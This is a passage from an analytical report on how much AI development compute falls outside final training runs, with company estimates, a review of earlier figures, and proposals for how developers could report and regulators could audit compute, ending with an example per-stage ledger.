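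Removing the Hailuo models lowers the median share to 12.2%, close to Z.ai's. But that calculation removes only Hailuo's final training and leaves its experiments in the R&D total. Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. If it also used 32.7% of R&D compute, the share for the remaining models would be about 18%.

The spending totals also have problems. Epoch AI, in a separate breakdown of company accounts, puts MiniMax's R&D compute spending at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu give for the twelve months ending on the same date. If MiniMax spent at the same monthly rate in late 2024, the twelve-month total would be $189 million and the final run's share would be 17%. Spending was probably lower in late 2024, so the share should be between 17% and 22%.

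For Z.ai, the same breakdown gives $183 million for the first half of 2025. Only $33 million of the $216 million would then fall in the previous six months, so either spending rose more than fivefold or the two figures cover different things. Z.ai's total also includes only fees paid to outside compute providers. Adding the cost of its own hardware would raise the R&D total, and would lower the final-run share unless the final runs used that hardware too.

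### Converting dollars to operations

All three shares measure spending. Research usually runs at lower utilisation than final training, so a dollar of research buys fewer operations. Suppose a company spends $100 on R&D compute, with $90 going to research and $10 to final runs. If a dollar buys one unit of operations in research and two in final runs, research accounts for 90 units and the final runs for 20. The final-run share is then 20/110, or 18% of operations, compared with 10% of spending.

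The general formula is:

factor in operations = 1 + (factor in spending − 1) ÷ *k*

Here *k* is the number of operations per dollar in final runs divided by the number per dollar in other R&D. The table uses *k* = 2.

| Company | Share of spending | Factor in spending | Share of operations | Factor in operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 10.4 | 18% | 5.7 |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 4.4 | 37% | 2.7 |
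| Z.ai | 12.3% | 8.1 | 22% | 4.6 |

Neither Epoch AI nor the companies have published a measurement of *k*, and 2 is only a plausible value. It could even be below 1, because RL has low utilisation, so a final run that consists mostly of RL might perform fewer operations per dollar than research that consists mostly of small pretraining runs. With *k* = 0.5, a 10% share of spending becomes a 5% share of operations, and the factor rises to 19. Such a low *k* is unlikely for OpenAI in 2024, when GPT-4.5's pretraining dominated the final runs, but more plausible for a developer that puts most of a model's compute into RL.

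### What the company shares combine

The shares cover all of a company's R&D compute, including what it spends on video generators, basic research and models it never released. They also count synthetic data generation and any separate teacher models outside the final runs, so some of the "missing" 77% to 90% belongs in the contribution totals of released models as well as their development totals. The final-run figures count a shared base model once, so they are close to a weight-lineage total for all the company's models.

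Growth can inflate the factor too. A year's R&D spending goes partly to models that will appear later, when the company's runs will be larger. For example, a developer might do all its research a year before the matching final runs, with both kinds of spending rising 80% a year. If its research costs nine times as much as the same year's final runs, it costs only five times as much as the final runs it prepares for. The apparent factor is 10, but the factor for each generation of models is 6.

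The company shares can't be used to find a factor for post-training. Suppose a company's final runs use 9 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for post-training, and its other R&D uses 90, so that final runs make up 10% of the total. The factor for post-training would be 19 if 20% of the other R&D compute went into post-training experiments, and 46 if half did. Olmo 3's logs remain the best evidence on this factor because they separate the stages.

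### Why an earlier estimate was lower

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimated in 2024 that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run, with a median of 2.2. The final run's share would then be 25% to 83%, with a median of 45%. The estimate covers experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning, and rests on four pieces of evidence:

- The smaller versions of GPT-3 used 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, or about 14% as much as the main run. This gives a minimum factor of 1.14, since it leaves out failures and other experiments.
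- For BLOOM, smaller models took about 63% of the compute, which gives a factor of 2.7.
- The developers of Meta's OPT-175B put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.
- One estimate for all of Meta's AI infrastructure gave a ratio of 1 to 2 between experiments and training, or a factor of 1.5. But "training" there included retraining and further tuning of settings.

The upper limit of 4 is a judgement about how many large experiments a developer might need before the main run. The researchers used the range to estimate that the hardware for GPT-4's whole development cost $90 million, compared with $40 million for the hardware and energy of the final run.

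The evidence came from language models built from 2020 to 2022, before developers began scaling up RL for reasoning. More training stages need more experiments, so the factor for a single model has probably risen since. But this explains little of the gap for OpenAI in 2024, when most of its final-run spending still went into one large pretraining run.

Differences in scope and units explain more. The 2024 estimate covers work on one model, while the company shares include research for every product. The 2024 estimate also scales up compute, not spending. After the utilisation correction with *k* = 2, MiniMax's factor of 2.7 falls inside the older range, and those for Z.ai and OpenAI are only moderately above it. But scope doesn't explain everything, since Olmo 3 was a single project and had a factor of 5.6 in GPU-hours.

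### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The best-known training cost for a Chinese model, DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3, covers only the final run. The technical report explicitly excludes earlier research and ablations on architectures, algorithms and data, but people often quoted the figure as the cost of building the model.

DeepSeek hasn't published the excluded spending. If its final-run share matched MiniMax's, its R&D compute for V3 would have cost about $25 million. The figure would be about $45 million with Z.ai's share and $58 million with OpenAI's. These figures illustrate how much the exclusion could cover, but they aren't estimates, since a company-wide share may not apply to a single model.

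Comparing OpenAI's total R&D compute spending with the cost of DeepSeek's final run greatly exaggerates DeepSeek's advantage. OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D compute in 2024 is about 900 times DeepSeek's $5.576 million. The middle estimate for GPT-4.5's final run, $390 million, is about 70 times DeepSeek's figure, so the first comparison overstates the difference almost thirteenfold. Even the comparison of final runs doesn't measure efficiency, because the models are very different sizes.

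### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Whether GPT-5 or GPT-4.5 used more compute probably depends on which total is counted. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 had the smaller final run but probably took more compute to develop.

OpenAI could get more from reasoning training than from a larger base model. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning training methods gave the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a developer that once spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million of pretraining and the same post-training budget. OpenAI could in principle have applied the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but experiments on a larger model take more time and compute, and competitors were putting pressure on OpenAI to release something soon. Epoch AI concludes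 that OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could.

The final run doesn't include the experiments needed for this. OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI infers from this that development compute rose. Later figures support an increase, though perhaps a smaller one. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and the group's September update estimates that R&D took roughly half of OpenAI's compute that year. R&D would then have cost about $8 billion.

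This evidence is indirect, because the spending also covers OpenAI's other models. If half of the $5 billion in 2024 went into GPT-4.5, GPT-5 would have needed more than 31% of the $8 billion in 2025 to exceed that amount. That seems likely for the company's main release of the year, but OpenAI hasn't published a figure, and work on both models may have crossed from one year into the next. The claim that GPT-5 had the smaller final run is also an estimate. If both inferences are right, counting only final runs would show OpenAI's compute falling between the two models while its research effort grew.

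### What newer filings add

Denain and Wu hoped that stock-market filings by SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI would make more estimates possible. As of early December 2026, Epoch AI doesn't appear to have published a new estimate of the final-run share. Its September update still refers to the 2024 estimate for OpenAI. Its listing *The finances of AI*, updated in late November, includes newer work on total spending but none on final runs.

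The most detailed new spending figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports $5.6 billion for the second quarter alone. Neither article separates compute spending on research from compute spending on serving customers.

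Epoch AI estimates from press reports of Anthropic's finances that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference compute in 2025, so R&D took roughly 60% of the combined amount. Epoch AI derived the inference figure from a reported profit margin.

Anthropic says that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which gives a rough idea of the cost of one model. On the H800 chips that Denain and Wu assume, at $2 an hour, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $190 million at 30% utilisation and $560 million at 10%, or 2% to 6% of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026. These percentages aren't the share spent on final runs, because Anthropic released several models, some of which may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and it uses a mixture of chips with different prices.

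OpenAI filed for its own listing confidentially, but Zitron (2026) obtained its audited accounts for 2025 (*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*). *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the accounts, gives R&D expenses of $19.18 billion, including $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft. If all of that payment was for compute, OpenAI spent at least $10.59 billion on R&D compute, about a third more than the $8 billion estimated above. But the summary doesn't list the payment as compute, and the rest of the R&D expenses could include both staff and other cloud providers.

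SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, is harder to assess. EMARKETER's *IPOs test investor appetite for unprofitable AI giants* reports a first-quarter loss of $4.3 billion on revenue of roughly $5 billion, but these figures cover the whole company, including its space business. Spending on AI data centres would also overstate what xAI spends on its own research because, as Epoch AI notes, SpaceX rents some of that capacity to Anthropic and Google.

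Even with a clear figure for R&D compute, calculating how much is left out would also require an estimate of the compute used in final training runs. Denain and Wu could estimate final-run costs for MiniMax and Z.ai because those companies had published most of their models. For OpenAI, Epoch AI had to infer the size of GPT-4.5's cluster partly from satellite images of a data centre in Arizona.

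## What should a compute report contain, and how could it be checked?

Analysts wouldn't need satellite images to estimate a final run if developers reported their compute stage by stage. Casper and colleagues, Erben and colleagues and the European Commission each describe how a developer could report its compute, but they differ in how much detail they want and how much error they allow. Some of the allowed errors are as large as the compute of a whole post-training stage.

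### Itemised reports

Casper and colleagues want an auditable report with an entry for each activity in data preparation, pretraining, fine-tuning and testing. Each entry would describe the activity and its purpose, and give its cost and compute with the calculations. The developer would also have to explain any estimates and say why it left out any open resources or work done only to reduce risk, so an auditor could see what is missing.

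These reasons matter because developers could abuse the exemptions. For example, a developer could publish a partly trained base model, continue training it, and exclude the earlier compute by classing the base model as an open resource. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators could still count anything the developer had released in roughly the six months before the project began. An auditor would then need the base model's release date as well as its compute.

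Some entries can only be estimates. A developer that buys answers from another company's closed model doesn't know how many operations they took, but it can estimate the number from the price. At $2 per GPU-hour, $100,000 of queries would correspond to 50,000 GPU-hours, or fewer if the price includes a profit. Casper and colleagues accept such estimates if the report justifies them. They also acknowledge that detailed reports would create extra work and could expose sensitive information.

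### Two estimates for one run

Erben and colleagues ask for less detail and more cross-checking. The developer would estimate its compute once from hardware use and once from parameters and tokens, then take the geometric mean (the square root of their product). For 23 models with both estimates, the two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. At that gap, the geometric mean differs from each estimate by a factor of about 1.18.

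The study is inconsistent about the formula, because its annex recommends the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower figure. The choice usually makes little difference. But if the two estimates were 7.2 and 14.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the geometric mean would be 10.2 × 10²⁴ and the harmonic mean 9.6 × 10²⁴, so only the geometric mean would exceed the EU threshold.

Averaging also assumes that the gap is measurement error, but in RL one estimate may have left out part of the compute. In the earlier example of an RL run that trained on only half of its rollouts, the standard formula gives 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, while an accurate hardware estimate, which includes generation, gives 5 × 10²¹. The geometric mean is 3.9 × 10²¹, which leaves out more than half of the generation compute. It would be better to find the missing tokens and add them to the count.

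The two estimates may not be independent either. Developers often calculate utilisation from the number of tokens the chips process per second. If a developer leaves the same tokens out of both calculations, both estimates will be too low but still agree.

### What the tolerances could hide

Erben and colleagues chose their 20% allowance for untracked items by rounding up the 18% error that remains after averaging the two estimates. The European Commission has no such allowance, but it accepts any estimation method if the developer judges the result accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The developer must document its method, assumptions and the uncertainty.

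Suppose a developer reports 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining and leaves out post-training. The table shows whether the omission would fit within each tolerance.

| Post-training, FLOP (× 10²⁴) | True total (× 10²⁴) | Share of true total | Within the 20% allowance? | Relative to reported figure | Within the 30% margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 1% | Yes | 1% | Yes |
| 2.0 | 11.0 | 18% | Yes | 22% | Yes |
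| 2.5 | 11.5 | 22% | No | 28% | Yes |
| 3.0 | 12.0 | 25% | No | 33% | No |

If post-training used 2.0 or 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the omission would keep the reported figure below the EU threshold when the true total is above it. The margin exists because precise estimates can be difficult, especially before training ends, so the Commission probably wouldn't accept a deliberate omission. But a regulator who receives only one number can't tell a missing stage from an honest error.

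For most models, neither tolerance would change the legal result. The 20% allowance can hide a crossing of the threshold only if the tracked compute is between 8 and 10 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the 30% margin can do so only if the reported figure is between 7.7 and 10 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated pretraining compute, 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is in both ranges. The post-training of a model like Composer 2.5 is far too large a share of the total to fit within either tolerance.

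If compute reports left out small stages, anyone studying post-training would lose information at every scale. RL for Olmo 3's 32B Think model took less than 1% as many operations as pretraining, so a report could omit it. The omitted share would be larger in GPU-hours, because RL usually runs at lower utilisation.

### What hardware logs can settle

Erben and colleagues prefer hardware measurements for regulation because they capture all the work done on a developer's own chips, whatever the training method, and reveal little about the model's design. Logs of chip use therefore give an upper limit on how much of a cluster's compute could have gone into any one model.

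An auditor can trace which runs led to the released weights if each job's record names the checkpoint it started from and the one it saved. Chip logs alone can't show which model a job contributed to, because generating rollouts uses a chip in much the same way as serving customers, and developers may use the results of one sweep for several models. Labelling each job helps, but a job's role can change later, as when Meta averaged the weights of experimental runs into Llama 3.

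Jobs that share a chip are harder to separate. According to Erben and colleagues, current tools can't measure utilisation separately for each process on a GPU, or distinguish 16-bit training from 8-bit generation on the same device. They recommend assuming the peak speed of the smallest number format in use, which can double the estimate. A developer could instead run the tracked work on separate chips, though this would slow communication.

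Logs also miss work done elsewhere, such as queries to another company's model. They can be unwieldy too, since hardware in a cluster of 100,000 chips fails about every 30 minutes. Erben and colleagues would therefore accept averages instead of a log for every chip. Reporting averages for each job, rather than for the whole cluster, would keep the report short while still showing how the compute was divided between stages.

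### Checking declared runs

A regulator could start by comparing the developer's two estimates. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, but gaps of up to twofold are normal. The regulator could make a third estimate from energy use. If a run used 1,000 megawatt-hours and each chip, with its share of cooling, drew 1.25 kilowatts, the run took 800,000 GPU-hours. A developer could still pass all of these checks by submitting false but consistent figures.

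An auditor with access to the cluster's records could also check whether the chip-hours add up. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. If the developer attributes 50 million to listed training runs, 25 million to serving customers and 5 million to idle time, the remaining 7.6 million are unexplained. This check could reveal unreported experiments as well as unreported final runs, though it would depend on accurate job labels.

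Cloud companies could provide independent evidence, because they already record customers' chip use for billing. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for customers who use tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for a long period. That pattern fits pretraining better than RL, since a developer can spread rollout generation over smaller clusters. The records would give only an upper limit on the compute used, and a developer could split its work among several cloud companies or own its data centres. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so Erben and colleagues suggest developers might voluntarily request the records as proof of compliance.

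### Finding undeclared runs

To find undeclared runs, a regulator must first know who has enough chips. Erben and colleagues discuss requiring cloud companies to identify large customers, as banks must, and mapping large clusters from public announcements, chip sales, satellite images and energy use. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, roughly that of 100,000 H100 chips. At 30% utilisation, a cluster of that size performs 10²⁵ FLOP in about four days. A cluster a tenth that size would take about 39 days, so a map limited to the largest clusters would miss many that could train a model above the EU threshold.

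Unusually high benchmark scores could also prompt an investigation, since the relationship between compute and performance gives a rough idea of how much compute a model needed. However, this relationship comes mainly from pretraining. A distilled model can score far above what its own compute would predict, so a high score may point to a teacher model whose compute wasn't counted rather than a false report.

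Whistleblowers could be especially useful for experimental runs, because employees know why a run took place and what became of it. EU law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. Erben and colleagues also mention chips that would log their own activity for inspectors, but the technology wasn't available when they wrote in 2025.

### What research conferences ask

Research conferences already ask about failed runs. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) requires a checklist with every submission. Under the guidelines for its eighth item, authors should report the compute of each experimental run, an estimate of the total, and whether the whole project took more compute than the reported experiments, for example in "preliminary or failed experiments that didn't make it into the paper".

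The requirement is weaker than it sounds, because the question above these guidelines asks only whether readers have enough information to reproduce the experiments. Authors can therefore answer "Yes" without mentioning failed runs. The guidelines also ask whether the project took more compute, but not how much more. Answering "No" generally doesn't lead to rejection, although leaving out the checklist does.

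Other venues ask for less. ICML, another large conference, asks for the amount of compute and the type of hardware, according to *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025). ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for language-processing conferences, based much of its checklist on the 2021 NeurIPS version. In the compute item, reproduced in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026), it asks for the total computational budget but doesn't mention failed runs.

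Individual answers show how loosely authors interpret the NeurIPS item:

| Paper | Answer | What the authors disclose in the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* | Yes | Four H100 chips for the main runs, with no hours |
| *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits* (2026) | Yes | Chips, but explicitly no running times |
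| *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) | Yes | An appendix covering experiments that took considerable compute |
| *Causal Edit Serialization* (2026) | Yes | GPU-hours in an appendix, and a statement that the totals exclude preliminary experiments |
| *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) | Yes | GPU-hours for each group of experiments |
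| *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (2026) | No | Small experiments that took minutes to hours on one processor |

The most detailed answer, in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, lists about 1,570 GPU-hours, including evaluation and a retraining check, but doesn't mention failed runs. Only the answer in *Causal Edit Serialization* acknowledges preliminary experiments, and the guidelines require no more than that acknowledgment. These six papers aren't a random sample, so they can't show how common each kind of answer is.

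Broader evidence also points to incomplete reporting. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined 13,921 papers from leading language-processing conferences. It found an identifiable GPU model in 49.6% of them, and both the model and the number of GPUs in 38.5%. Some of the other papers may not have used GPUs. But even when a paper gives both details, readers can't calculate its compute without knowing how long the GPUs ran.

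### A ledger for one model

A useful report can fit on one page. The example below is for an invented model with 30 billion parameters, pretrained on 10 trillion tokens. It assumes 30% utilisation for pretraining, mid-training and SFT, and 10% for RL and data generation.

| Stage | Starting checkpoint | Chip | GPU-hours | FLOP (× 10²¹) | Generation's share of FLOP | Fate of weights and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
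| Pretraining | New weights | H100 | 1,685,200 | 1,800.0 | 0% | Weights kept as Base |
| Mid-training | Base | H100 | 33,700 | 36.0 | 0% | Weights kept as Base-2 |
| RL for a mathematics teacher | Base-2 | H100 | 40,400 | 14.4 | 25% | Weights discarded after Teacher wrote the SFT data |
| Writing the SFT data | Teacher | A100 | 21,400 | 2.4 | 100% | 10 billion of 40 billion tokens kept, none published |
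| SFT, two epochs | Base-2 | H100 | 3,400 | 3.6 | 0% | Weights kept as Student |
| Final RL | Student | H100 | 52,200 | 18.6 | 32% | Weights released, rollouts deleted |

The second part lists development runs by stage, with an assumed utilisation of 5% for RL and 20% for the rest.

| Stage | Runs | H100 GPU-hours | FLOP (× 10²¹) | What the runs left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 60 | 900,000 | 641 | Architecture and data mixture |
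| Mid-training | 40 | 300,000 | 214 | Data mixture |
| Teacher's RL | 12 | 160,000 | 28 | Settings; three runs crashed |
| SFT and its data | 50 | 40,000 | 28 | Filters and learning rate |
| Final RL | 25 | 400,000 | 71 | Settings and a repaired grader; six runs failed |

Readers can calculate the total they need from these rows. The weight-lineage total is 1,858 × 10²¹ FLOP, the contribution total is 1,875 × 10²¹ and the development total is about 2,857 × 10²¹. The whole project used 1.5 times as many operations as the final runs, and about twice as many H100 GPU-hours. Post-training as a whole used 7.5 times as many operations as its final runs, and 12.5 times as many H100 GPU-hours. The A100 hours are counted separately, as the data-generation hours were for Olmo 3.

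For the EU's cumulative total, the developer would add the 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP used to generate the private SFT data to the weight-lineage total, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Under the 20% allowance that Erben and colleagues propose, the developer wouldn't have to itemise any of the five stages after pretraining, because together they make up only 4% of the contribution total.
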